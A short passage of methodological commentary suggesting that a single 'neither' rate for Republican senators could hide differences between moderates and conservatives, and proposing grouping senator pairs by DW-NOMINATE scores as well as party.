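A single "neither" rate for all Republicans could also hide a difference between moderates (such as Collins and Lisa Murkowski) and conservatives (such as Cruz and Cornyn). Grouping the pairs by an outside measure such as DW-NOMINATE, as well as by party, would show whether the "neither" rate is higher for pairs of more conservative senators.
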